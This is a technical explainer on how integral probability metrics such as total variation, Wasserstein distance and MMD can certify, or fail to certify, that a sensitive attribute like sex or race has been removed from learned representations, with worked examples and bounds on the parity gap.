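# Certifying the removal of sensitive information from learned representations with integral probability metrics

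## What does it mean to remove an attribute from a representation?

Machine-learning systems often work in two stages. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns an input such as a photograph or a loan application into a representation, a fixed-length list of numbers. Other models then use the representation to make predictions. It usually contains more information than the predictions require. For example, the numbers that let a system recognise a face can also reveal the person's sex. Since Richard Zemel and colleagues opened the field of fair representation learning in 2013, researchers have tried to build encoders that keep the useful information and remove a chosen sensitive attribute. A certificate adds a proven limit on how well anyone could recover that attribute from the released representation. One way to prove such a limit is to use integral probability metrics, a family of distances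 between probability distributions.

X is the input, h is the encoder, Z = h(X) is the representation and S is the sensitive attribute. In what follows, S is either 0 or 1, so it splits people into two groups.

### Producers and consumers

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) describes a data producer, who holds the raw data, including S, and releases only Z, and data consumers, who train predictors on Z for their own purposes. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes the same setup with a data owner who sells representations to vendors and cannot tell whether a vendor is indifferent or adversarial. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are biased, while an adversarial vendor sets out to discriminate.

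The same setting occurs in privacy. In *TEMPER* (2026), an operator stores transformed face-recognition templates instead of the originals. The attacker has some people's templates and attribute labels, trains a classifier of any kind on them, and uses it to predict the attribute for other people.

Deleting the column that records S does not remove all the information about S, because other columns are correlated with it. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual example that, in the United States, a good deal about a person's ethnicity can be inferred from their ZIP code. The encoder therefore also has to remove the information about S that the other columns carry.

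Ideally, Z is independent of the attribute, meaning that it has the same distribution in both groups. Independence alone is not enough, since an encoder that maps everybody to the same constant achieves it but is useless. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) therefore defines perfect erasure to require that Z be independent of the attribute and keep the most information about X of any deterministic representation with that property. Real encoders only approach independence, so the producer needs a numerical measure of the remaining dependence. That measure has to hold for every later predictor, because the producer cannot control which models people train on Z after releasing it.

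### Why a failed probe proves little

The common way to check whether a sensitive attribute S has been removed from a representation Z is to train a probe, a model that predicts S from Z. If the probe beats guessing, Z still contains information about S, but if it doesn't, that shows only that one architecture, trained once on one sample, failed to recover S.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text encoders against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the writer's demographic attributes from the representation. The encoders were trained to make those predictions fail, and by the end the adversary did no better than chance on held-out data. But a new classifier trained on the same encoded sentences recovered the attributes with substantially higher accuracy, so the training had worked only against the original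 adversary.

Cerrato and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with eight fair-representation methods, six datasets and about 110,000 fits. Instead of the usual few hand-picked probes, they used automated machine learning, which is software that searches over models and settings by itself. For the deterministic methods that did not round their outputs to a few levels, the models it found predicted S well above guessing at many or all settings of the fairness weight. Some of these methods had made fair-looking decisions on the task they were trained for, so a producer who checked only those decisions would have released a representation without knowing that it leaked S.

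*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) distinguishes hidden information from removed information. If one predictor does badly, the information may just be hidden, and a different decoder may still find it. Removal is complete only if no decoder can predict the label better than one that ignores Z and uses only the label frequencies. A valid measure of leakage therefore has to take a maximum over predictors, and a probe is only one of them.

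### Advantage, parity gap and total variation

Take a predictor g that reads Z and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is

advantage(g) = | P(g(Z) = 1 given S = 1) − P(g(Z) = 1 given S = 0) |.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, use this as their measure of attribute inference. It is 0 when the output carries no information about S, and 1 when the output gives S (or its opposite) every time. They prefer it to plain accuracy because group sizes do not affect it. If 95% of the people in a file belong to group 0, a predictor that always answers 0 is right 95% of the time, but its advantage is 0.

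Now suppose g is a lender's approval rule and has nothing to do with guessing S. The same formula gives the difference between the two groups' approval rates, which the fairness literature calls the demographic parity gap. So the advantage and the parity gap are one number under two names, and a limit on what a snoop can infer is at the same time a limit on how unequal a lender's approvals can be. (With more than two groups, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, take the largest gap between any pair.)

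Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of Z in the two groups. Their total variation is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event:

TV(P₀, P₁) = max over events A of | P₁(A) − P₀(A) |.

The representations on which g outputs 1 form an event, and every event arises this way from some g. Total variation is therefore the largest advantage any predictor can have.

It also fixes how well the best possible snoop can guess. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates in the two groups, so that a coin flip scores 50% whatever the group sizes:

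balanced accuracy(g) = ½ [ P₀(g = 0) + P₁(g = 1) ].

Because P₀(g = 0) = 1 − P₀(g = 1), this equals ½ [ 1 + P₁(g = 1) − P₀(g = 1) ]. The difference inside the bracket can reach the total variation and cannot exceed it; if the largest difference has the wrong sign, swapping g's two outputs puts it right. Hence

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

The rule that attains it outputs 1 wherever Z is at least as likely under P₁ as under P₀.

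A small example makes this concrete. Suppose the encoder can output only three codes.

| Code | Probability in group 0 | Probability in group 1 | Difference | Best guess of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | either |
| c | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 1 |

The largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event is 0.2, so the total variation is 0.2 and the best balanced accuracy is 60%. Guessing 1 on code c and 0 on the others achieves this accuracy, because it is right for 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. A lender who approves only code c approves 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a parity gap of 0.2, which is the largest this representation allows. A lender who approves only code b has no parity gap. Similarly, a probe that output 1 only on code b would detect no difference between the groups, even though the representation still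 leaks group membership.

A limit on how well any adversary can guess S from Z also limits the parity gap of every decision rule built on Z, even the rule of a lender who never thought about S. Madras and colleagues prove this by reading a rule's output as a guess of the group, flipped if necessary. The advantage of that guess equals the rule's parity gap. The best possible adversary does at least as well as this guess, so its advantage is an upper limit on the gap.

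### From total variation to integral probability metrics

Total variation covers every predictor, but it is hard to estimate from samples, which is a reason to use other distances. Representations are usually continuous vectors with hundreds of entries, and two finite samples of such vectors almost never share a point. A function that equals 1 on one group's sampled points and 0 on the other's will then have sample means that differ by 1, even if the two distributions are identical. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) show in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that the plain sample estimate of total variation is not consistent, so more data need not bring it to the true value.

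The way out is to forbid such contrived functions. Choose a class F of functions on the representation space, the test class, and ask how far apart the two groups' averages can get for a function in that class:

IPM(P₀, P₁) = sup over f in F of | E f(Z₀) − E f(Z₁) |.

Here Z₀ and Z₁ are representations drawn from group 0 and group 1, E is the average, and "sup" is the largest value, or the limit the values approach. This is an integral probability metric. The choice of F determines which metric it is, and three choices are standard.

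The first choice is all functions with values between 0 and 1, which gives total variation back. Such an f can stand for a predictor that flips a biased coin, with f(z) as its probability of outputting 1, so randomising does not help a snoop. (Sriperumbudur and colleagues let f run from −1 to 1, which doubles every value. Readers who compare papers need to check which convention is in use.)

For the Wasserstein distance, F contains the functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which |f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖ holds for all pairs of points, so it limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the Wasserstein distance is also the least work, measured as mass times distance, needed to reshape P₀ into P₁ if both are thought of as piles of earth. If the codes a, b and c lie at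 0, 1 and 2 on a line, turning group 0 into group 1 means moving 0.2 of the mass from a to c, a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.4. If the codes lie at 0, 0.01 and 0.02 instead, the Wasserstein distance drops to 0.004, but the total variation is still 0.2 because it doesn't depend on how far apart the codes are.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that scores how similar two points are. The popular Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Fixing one of the two points gives a function of the other, and weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, form a space of functions. Each function in the space has a norm, a measure of size that for the Gaussian kernel grows as the function gets taller or more jagged. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines MMD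 as the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over the space's unit ball, the functions with norm at most 1.

The attraction of MMD is that nobody has to search for the best f. In this space, averaging f over a distribution is the same as taking the inner product of f with one fixed function, the distribution's mean bump μ = E k(·, Z). The difference in averages is then the inner product of f with μ₀ − μ₁, and over the unit ball its largest value is the length ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖. Squaring the length and multiplying out, as *Kernel-Based Testing for Single-Cell Differential Analysis* (2023) does line by line, gives

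MMD² = E k(Z₀, Z₀′) + E k(Z₁, Z₁′) − 2 E k(Z₀, Z₁),

where the prime marks a second, independent draw from the same group. In words: similarity within group 0, plus similarity within group 1, minus twice the similarity across the groups. For the three codes, take the crudest kernel, which scores 1 if two codes match and 0 if they don't. The terms are 0.38, 0.34 and 2 × 0.32, so MMD² is 0.08 and MMD is about 0.28. That is larger than the total variation of 0.2, which looks alarming and isn't. The unit ball of this kernel contains functions whose values span a range of about 1.4, so the two numbers are on different scales.

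A larger test class F picks up subtler differences between the groups, but it also overfits the sample more easily and is harder to compute with, according to *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats the Wasserstein class as rather too large and the Gaussian-kernel class, which holds only extremely smooth functions, as too small. The choice also matters for certification because a small IPM directly limits the parity gap of those predictors that belong to the test class, as *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out.

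### What a certificate has to state

A complete certificate might read (with invented figures): "With 95% confidence, no predictor that takes only Z as input has an advantage above 0.15 in predicting gender in the population from which we drew these 20,000 records." This specifies an attribute, a population, a class of predictors, a bound and a confidence level, and omitting any one of them makes the rest much less meaningful.

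The attribute matters because a representation can be independent of gender and still reveal race. P₀ and P₁ also describe particular groups of people, so the population matters too, and a bound for one country's loan applicants does not apply to another's.

Jovanović and colleagues want the class of predictors to contain every possible model. They reject certificates that hold only for a narrower class, such as kernel models, because the producer has no control over what consumers train. A certificate built on the Wasserstein distance or MMD covers a narrower class, and anyone reporting one should say so. The phrase "only input" also limits which predictors count. *TEMPER* considers only attacks on people whose labels the attacker does not already hold, because an attacker who can identify a person and look up the label has no need of a classifier. Zhao and colleagues likewise assume an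 adversary with no outside information.

The bound must be below 1 to be informative, since no advantage can exceed 1. Jovanović and colleagues list this requirement explicitly because many earlier papers proved bounds whose values nobody could compute on a real dataset.

The confidence level accounts for the chance that the producer's finite sample makes the groups look more alike than they are. A 95% certificate comes from a procedure whose bound is too low for at most 5% of samples. Luo and colleagues warn that many published bounds lack this protection because they are estimated on the encoder's training data and can come out too low. A bound that holds only on average over samples, or only as the sample size goes to infinity, gives no assurance about the file the producer has.

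### Removing an attribute is not deleting a record

"Certified removal" has another established meaning. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) uses it for removing a person's data from a trained model when they withdraw it. The standard is indistinguishability from a model trained without that record. After the removal procedure, the probability that the model falls in any given set must be within a factor of e^ε of what it would be if the record had never been used, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The information being protected is whether the record was in the training set.

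Attribute removal compares two groups of people under a single encoder. The sensitive attribute belongs to whoever the input describes, including people who were never in the training data. An encoder can satisfy attribute removal without satisfying data deletion, and vice versa. If an operator deletes a woman's photograph from a face encoder's training set to Guo and colleagues' standard, the encoder's output may still reveal her sex the next time a camera captures her face. An encoder whose output is independent of sex may still reveal that her photograph was used to train it. Unlearning differs from both because it tries to remove a body of knowledge from a trained model, rather than a record or a label that divides people into groups.

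## How does a small distance limit what a predictor can extract?

An IPM is a maximum over a test class F, so it limits every function in F at once. For any f in F,

| E f(Z₀) − E f(Z₁) | ≤ IPM(P₀, P₁).

The inequality holds because its left side is one of the values over which the IPM takes its maximum. If the IPM is 0.03, the average of any score in the class differs by at most 0.03 between the groups, regardless of who trained the score or why.

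### Steeper predictors get a weaker bound

Few useful predictors lie exactly in the test class, but many are multiples of functions that do. Suppose f/c belongs to F for some positive number c. Apply the bound to f/c, multiply both sides by c, and the result is

| E f(Z₀) − E f(Z₁) | ≤ c · IPM(P₀, P₁).

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, dividing it by L puts it in the test class for the Wasserstein distance W, so its averages over the two groups differ by at most L · W. A linear score w·z has L = ‖w‖, the length of its weight vector. Logistic regression passes this score through an S-shaped curve with slope at most ¼, so its constant is at most ‖w‖/4. With ‖w‖ = 8 and W = 0.03, the average predicted probabilities in the two groups differ by at most 0.06. For a neural network, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on L. This limit grows quickly, reaching 125 for three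 layers that can each stretch distances fivefold.

For MMD the scaling factor is the kernel norm, and the bound is ‖f‖ · MMD. The norm is easy to compute for a kernel machine, a predictor of the form f(z) = Σ aᵢ k(z, zᵢ), because

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

Suppose the kernel k equals 1 for identical points and 0.5 for the pair z₁, z₂. The function f(z) = 3k(z, z₁) − 3k(z, z₂) then has squared norm 9 + 9 − 9 = 9, so ‖f‖ = 3. If the MMD between the two groups is 0.02, their averages of f differ by at most 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. Adding a constant to f shifts both averages equally, so a kernel machine's offset does not affect the bound.

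### From the average score to all the scores

Fairness measures often apply a function φ to the score before comparing averages. Kim and colleagues give three examples of φ. If φ leaves the score unchanged, the measure is the difference in average scores. If φ is the hinge function, max(w + 1, 0), the measure is a continuous stand-in for a yes/no decision. If φ(w) is 1 for w ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, the measure is the ordinary demographic parity gap. The measure cannot exceed the IPM whenever the combined function φ(f(z)) is in the test class.

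When one function is applied to the output of another, the Lipschitz constant of the result is at most the product of their constants. The hinge has constant 1, so applying it to a score with constant L gives a function with constant at most L. This kind of bound can fail for kernel norms. The functions in the Gaussian kernel's space are all extremely smooth, but the hinge has a corner, so applying it to a score in the space can produce a function outside the space.

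The multiplication rule also gives a stronger result for the Wasserstein distance. Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks*, prove it for encoders that build a person's representation partly from data about their contacts, though the argument works for any encoder. Let Q₀ and Q₁ be the distributions of the score f(Z) in the two groups. Take any function g of the score with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Then g(f(z)) has constant at most L, so its group averages differ by at most L · W(P₀, P₁). This holds for every such g, and the largest difference over all of them is W(Q₀, Q₁). Hence

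W(Q₀, Q₁) ≤ L · W(P₀, P₁).

So the bound limits how far apart the two groups' whole score distributions can be, which is more than a limit on their means.

### What happens when a score becomes a decision

A lender usually approves an applicant when the score exceeds a threshold τ, so the decision jumps from 0 to 1 at τ. A function with such a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so L · W does not limit the parity gap at that threshold, however small W is, unless W is exactly 0.

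Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates either. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.5, while half of group 1 scores 0.3 and the other half 0.7, so both groups average 0.5. A lender who approves scores above 0.6 approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

Checking parity at the threshold in use is a fragile remedy. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) points out that parity at one threshold need not hold at another. *AdapFair* (2024) adds that a small adjustment can flip the decisions for many people with scores near the boundary, and that a threshold that balances the groups in one dataset may not balance them in another.

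What the Wasserstein distance does control is the parity gap averaged over thresholds. For scores between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that

W(Q₀, Q₁) = average over τ of | P(f(Z₀) > τ) − P(f(Z₁) > τ) |,

with τ spread uniformly from 0 to 1. The reason is geometric. On a line, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, and the height of that area at τ is the parity gap at τ. In the lending example the gap is 0.5 for every threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.2. That is also the distance everybody's score would have to move to make the groups match.

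Combining this with the result of Liao and colleagues shows that the average parity gap over thresholds is at most L · W(P₀, P₁). The share of thresholds with a gap above t is therefore at most L · W/t. If L · W is 0.01, at most a tenth of thresholds have a gap above 0.1. This gives some assurance about a lender who sets the threshold without regard to where the groups differ, but none about an adversary, who will look for the worst threshold and use it.

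If the two score distributions are identical, parity holds at every threshold. Jiang and colleagues call this strong demographic parity. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) proposes a relaxed version, on the grounds that exact fairness is almost always unachievable when usefulness also matters.

### Two points a hundredth apart

The trouble with thresholds shows up most clearly in the simplest possible representation. Suppose an encoder gives everybody in group 0 the value 0 and everybody in group 1 the value 0.01. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, because all the mass has to move by 0.01. For MMD, take a Gaussian kernel of width 1, k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)²/2). Similarity is 1 within each group and exp(−0.00005) across them, so

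MMD² = 1 + 1 − 2 exp(−0.00005) ≈ 0.0001,

and MMD is about 0.01 too. Both numbers look reassuring. Yet the rule "output 1 if z is above 0.005" identifies everybody's group correctly. Its advantage is 1, and so is the total variation.

An attacker can separate the groups without a jump. The function f(z) = 100z outputs 0 for group 0 and 1 for group 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 100, so the bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which rules nothing out. The MMD bound also rules nothing out for any function whose kernel norm is about 100 or more. Ordinary logistic regression with a weight of 1,000 and a midpoint of 0.005 outputs about 0.007 for group 0 and 0.993 for group 1.

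### Why a small IPM is compatible with perfect guessing

Sriperumbudur and colleagues connect IPMs to classification in a way that explains this example. Let π be the share of the population in group 1. Someone guesses the group with a score f, where a high score means group 1. Charge them a loss of −f(z)/π for each member of group 1 and f(z)/(1 − π) for each member of group 0. The average loss, called the risk, is

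π · E[−f(Z₁)/π] + (1 − π) · E[f(Z₀)/(1 − π)] = E f(Z₀) − E f(Z₁).

The group shares cancel, so group sizes don't affect the result, just as they don't affect the advantage. If the test class contains −f whenever it contains f, the lowest risk the guesser can achieve by choosing f from the class is exactly −IPM(P₀, P₁). An IPM therefore measures how well a restricted classifier can do, though under an unusual loss.

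The loss is linear in the score, so a correct guess with a score of 1 lowers the loss two hundred times as much as a correct guess with a score of 0.005. The error rate depends only on the score's sign. In the two-point example, the best function with Lipschitz constant 1 is f(z) = z − 0.005, which gives −0.005 to group 0 and +0.005 to group 1. Its risk is a negligible −0.01, even though it classifies every person correctly. Total variation does not have this problem because its test functions can be arbitrarily steep, so the best one jumps straight to its extreme values.

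The function that attains the MMD has the same property. Its sign assigns each point to the group whose members are more similar to it on average, which is the Parzen window classifier. This rule also makes no mistakes in the example, even though the two average similarities it compares are 1 and 0.99995.

When the Wasserstein distance between two groups is small, a function that separates them perfectly must be steep. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that any function that outputs at least +1 on every sampled point of one group and at most −1 on every sampled point of the other has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/W, where W is the distance between the two samples. For the two points, which are 0.01 apart, this bound is 200, exactly the slope of the straight line from −1 to +1 between them.

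Liao and colleagues turn steepness into a floor on an attacker's errors. If α is the share of group 0, any yes/no attacker with Lipschitz constant at most C is wrong about at least

min(α, 1 − α) · (1 − C · W)

of the population. With equal groups, C = 10 and W = 0.01, that means at least 45% errors, barely better than a coin. With C = 100 the floor is zero. The condition on the attacker is stricter than it looks. A yes/no function has Lipschitz constant C only if every representation it accepts lies at least 1/C away from every representation it rejects. If the encoder's possible outputs fill a connected region, the only yes/no functions with a finite constant are those that give everybody the same answer. The floor then covers no attacker worth worrying about.

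### When a distance of zero means that nothing is left

If the total variation or Wasserstein distance is exactly 0, the two groups have the same distribution of Z and no predictor can tell them apart. For MMD, this depends on the kernel. With the linear kernel k(z, z′) = z·z′, MMD is the distance between the two groups' means. If both groups have mean 0 but group 1 is more spread out, that distance is 0, but a predictor that guesses "group 1" for values far from 0 will still beat chance.

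A kernel is characteristic if MMD is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes this as losing no information when a distribution is mapped to its mean bump. The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are both characteristic on ordinary vector spaces. In *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) show that a bounded continuous kernel that depends only on z − z′ is characteristic exactly when its Fourier transform gives some weight to every band of frequencies. Squared MMD adds up the squared differences between the groups at each frequency, weighted by the kernel's Fourier transform, so it misses any differences confined to a band with zero weight.

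A positive weight can still be very small. The same paper proves that, for a broad family of characteristic kernels, clearly different distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to 0 if they differ at high enough frequencies.

Suppose group 0 follows the standard bell curve and group 1 follows that curve multiplied by 1 + sin(10z), which adds a fine ripple. The total variation distance is about 0.32, so guessing "group 1" wherever the sine is positive gives a balanced accuracy of about 66%. The Wasserstein distance is about 0.06. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the MMD is about 0.00000003, which is too small to distinguish from zero with a realistic sample. The Wasserstein distance is about two million times the MMD, although the two agreed almost exactly in the two-point example.

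A small distance under a Gaussian kernel gives only a loose bound for steep or wiggly predictors. The kernel's space can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes, but the approximations to steep or wiggly functions have very large norms, and the norm multiplies the bound.

Even so, an MMD of zero under a characteristic kernel shows that the groups' distributions are identical, which a list of passed tests cannot show. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, treat each fairness test as a function in the kernel's space, and the groups pass if the function has the same average on both. The difference in averages is the inner product of the function with μ₀ − μ₁, the difference between the groups' mean embeddings. Passing m tests therefore shows only that μ₀ − μ₁ is perpendicular to those m functions. If the distributions differ,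 μ₀ − μ₁ is not zero, and the groups fail the test given by the unit-norm function in its direction, with averages that differ by the full MMD.

Groups that nearly pass every test on a list can likewise still differ on a test outside it. Suppose the list has 100 tests of norm 1, all perpendicular to one another, and the groups differ by at most 0.01 on each. Together these tests can account for at most 0.1 of the MMD. If the MMD is 0.3, some further test of norm 1 still shows a difference of at least √(0.09 − 0.01), or about 0.28. Choosing the tests well reduces the difference that can remain. Matsui Smola and Smola find that, under a smoothness condition on the difference between the groups, the best tests lie along the directions in which the pooled data vary most. The worst remaining difference shrinks as the list grows, but in their worst case no finite list brings it to zero.

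### The units of Z matter

As with the codes a, b and c, shrinking Z lowers the Wasserstein distance without removing any information. An attacker can make the same predictions with a predictor that is steeper by the same factor, so the product L · W stays the same. But a producer who reports only W, or who fixes L in advance, will seem to have removed much of the information. A training procedure that penalises W can cause this shrinkage unintentionally. Many people standardise their inputs before fitting a model, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This reverses the shrinkage, and with groups of equal size it turns the values 0 and 0.01 into −1 and +1.

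MMD depends on units through the width of the kernel. For the two points, it is about 0.01 with width 1, about 0.1 with width 0.1, and about 1.41 with width 0.001, even though the representation is the same in all three cases. Park and colleagues say the width is difficult to choose in practice. A certificate that doesn't state the width is nearly meaningless.

Fixing the overall spread of Z helps only partly, because the group could be recorded in one direction with little variance while hundreds of other directions keep the spread up. Rescaling each coordinate separately fails if that direction combines several coordinates, and no linear rescaling solves the problem if the group is recorded in a fine-scale pattern in the distribution of Z.

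The table compares the three metrics for a score f on Z. In the total variation column, f takes values between 0 and 1.

| | Total variation | Wasserstein distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors covered | Every yes/no rule and every score | Scores with a known Lipschitz constant L | Functions in the kernel's space with a known norm |
| Limit on the difference in averages | TV | L · W | ‖f‖ · MMD |
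| Meaning of the value 0 | Identical groups; no predictor works | Identical groups; no predictor works | The same, but only if the kernel is characteristic |
| Meaning of a small positive value | Every predictor has a small advantage | Gently sloping scores have similar averages; a threshold may still separate the groups perfectly | Functions of small norm have similar averages; a threshold may still separate the groups, and fine ripples barely count |
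| Effect of multiplying Z by 10 | None | 10 times as large | The same as making the kernel 10 times narrower |

General inequalities connect the columns, but they give upper limits on W and MMD in terms of total variation, and a certificate needs the reverse. If all representations lie within a distance R of the origin, W is at most 2R times the total variation, as Liao and colleagues use in their proofs. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show in their classification paper that, for a kernel whose values never exceed 1, MMD is at most twice the total variation (on the scale from 0 to 1). A large W or MMD therefore proves that some predictor can recover the attribute, but a small one doesn't rule this out. For the two points, an MMD of 0.01 shows only that the total variation is at least 0.005, when it is actually 1. An upper limit for every predictor needs a further assumption, either about the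 predictors or about how the encoder spreads out its outputs.

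## What if the predictor lies outside the class the distance covers?

A bound that covers only predictors in the test class leaves out many that someone could use. Researchers can address this by proving that a small distance over a simple test class forces a small distance over a much larger one. They can also add random noise to Z before releasing it, so that small differences in the encoder's output can't sharply change any predictor's average output.

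### A test class of single sigmoids

Kim and colleagues use the functions of logistic regression as their simple class:

f(z) = s(θ·z + μ), with s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here s is the S-shaped sigmoid curve, θ can be any vector and μ any number. The resulting metric is the sigmoid IPM.

Because θ can be arbitrarily long, the class contains sigmoids so steep that they are nearly thresholds. Conversely, any sigmoid is an average of thresholds placed along its slope. The sigmoid IPM therefore equals the largest parity gap of any linear classifier, with any threshold. It is 1 for the two points a hundredth apart, while the Wasserstein distance and MMD are both about 0.01. Rescaling Z does not change it. It is 0 only if the two groups have the same distribution, because the distributions of all linear scores together determine the distribution of Z.

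When the sigmoid IPM is small but positive, a nonlinear predictor can still have a large parity gap. Suppose Z is uniform over the even numbers from 0 to 98 in group 0 and over the odd numbers from 1 to 99 in group 1. No threshold on Z gives a parity gap above 0.02, so the sigmoid IPM is 0.02. But a predictor that checks whether Z is odd identifies everyone's group. A guarantee for nonlinear predictors therefore has to limit how fast they can oscillate.

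One of the paper's theorems does this for functions that a neural network with a single hidden layer approximates well. Such a function is a sum of waves of the form cos(w·z + b), where a longer w means a faster wave. The theorem requires the total weight of the waves to be at most a, and the total of weight times frequency to be at most C. If δ is the sigmoid IPM, the average scores in the two groups then differ by at most

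c · δ^(1/3),

where c depends on a, C and the size of the region that Z occupies.

The proof approximates f with a sum of n sigmoids, with an error of at most a constant times 1/√n. Each sigmoid contributes at most a constant times δ to the difference between the groups, so together they contribute at most a constant times nδ. Increasing n lowers the first bound but raises the second, and the two balance when n is about δ^(−2/3). For δ = 0.001, this gives 100 sigmoids, and both bounds are 0.1, ignoring constants.

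Kim and colleagues suspect that the exponent 1/3 can be improved, and a more direct argument raises it to 1. A single wave depends on z only through the linear score w·z, and the shares of the two groups with scores below any given threshold differ by at most δ. The group averages of the wave therefore differ by at most δ times the length of the interval over which w·z ranges. If all representations lie within a distance R of the origin, that length is at most 2R‖w‖. Adding up the waves gives a bound of 2RC · δ. C grows with the frequencies of the waves, so the bound is too loose to constrain the odd-or-even rule, whose wave goes through about fifty cycles over the range of Z.

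### Very smooth predictors

The other main theorem covers functions with derivatives of every order, provided that these do not grow too fast. For a representation with m coordinates, the partial derivative taken r₁ times in the first coordinate, r₂ times in the second and so on must not exceed

√(r₁! r₂! ⋯ rₘ!) · B^(r₁ + r₂ + ⋯ + rₘ)

for some fixed B. The class includes every function of limited norm in the Gaussian kernel's space, and the bound is linear, c · δ.

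The proof expands f as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the coordinates. Each product is a weighted sum of powers of linear scores. For instance,

z₁z₂ = ¼ (z₁ + z₂)² − ¼ (z₁ − z₂)².

The sigmoid IPM bounds the difference between the groups for every power of a linear score, and the condition on the derivatives makes the sum of the terms finite.

The proof's constant c is finite but can be very large, because the weights for a product of total degree r can add up to e^((m−1)r). The paper's encoder for US census records has m = 60. If B and the coordinates of Z are of ordinary size, c has more than 10⁵⁰ digits, so the theorem gives no usable number for that encoder.

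For the Gaussian kernel's functions, the argument about waves again does better. The differences between the groups that enter the MMD, one for each frequency w, are at most 2R‖w‖ · δ. Averaging over the frequencies that a kernel of width v uses gives

MMD ≤ 2R√m · δ / v.

With m = 60, R = v = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.15, so the average scores of a kernel machine of norm 1 differ by at most that much between the groups. The very large constant comes from the method of proof, and the metric is more useful than the theorem suggests.

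Neither theorem bounds the parity gap of a nonlinear decision rule. Both take the fairness function φ to be a power, φ(w) = w^k, so they bound differences in the mean of the score, the mean of its square and so on. Sums of such powers can approximate a smooth φ. Approximating a threshold closely requires high powers with large coefficients, and the constant in the bound grows with k. A further theorem in the paper's appendix covers every threshold, but only for linear scores.

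### The ReLU version

Park and colleagues wanted to cover predictors that are not infinitely smooth. They replace the sigmoid with a ReLU, the function max(t, 0) used throughout neural networks. The test functions are

f(z) = max(θ·z + μ, 0),

where θ has length 1, μ lies between −1 and 1, and all representations lie within distance 1 of the origin. These functions have Lipschitz constant 1, so the ReLU IPM never exceeds the Wasserstein distance. For the two points it is 0.01 again, and unlike the sigmoid IPM it shrinks when Z shrinks.

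The larger class here consists of functions with a given Hölder smoothness β, a count of derivatives that can be fractional. At β = 1, the class contains the functions whose largest absolute value and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1. At β = 2, the first derivatives must also be Lipschitz. At β = 2.5, the second derivatives must exist, and their values at two points may differ by at most a fixed multiple of the square root of the distance between the points.

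Let d be the dimension of Z and δ the ReLU IPM. For every function in the class, the group averages differ by at most

- c · δ if β is above (d + 3)/2,
- c · δ^(2β/(d+3)) if β is below (d + 3)/2.

The constant c depends on d and β, and the paper does not give its value.

As with the sigmoid, the proof approximates f by a weighted sum of units. The bound depends on the total weight M of the units, not their number, so the sum can have any number of units. The difference between the groups is then at most M · δ plus a multiple of the approximation error. By a theorem of Yang and Zhou, if f is smooth enough for its dimension, a fixed M is enough for any accuracy, which gives the bound linear in δ. For a rougher f, M must grow as the approximation improves. Even with unlimited units, the error falls only as M^(−2β/(d+3−2β)), and choosing M to balance the two terms gives the exponent 2β/(d + 3).

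That exponent gets very small as the dimension grows. The table applies the bound to Lipschitz predictors (β = 1) with c = 1. Kim and colleagues use 8 dimensions for a dataset of criminal records and 60 for the census data. The internal vectors of a medium-sized language model often have 4,096 dimensions.

| Dimension of Z | Exponent at β = 1 | Bound if the ReLU IPM is 0.01 | ReLU IPM needed for a bound of 0.1 | β needed for the linear bound |
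|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | above 5.5 |
| 60 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 3 × 10⁻³² | above 31.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.0005 | 0.998 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰⁵⁰ | above 2,049.5 |

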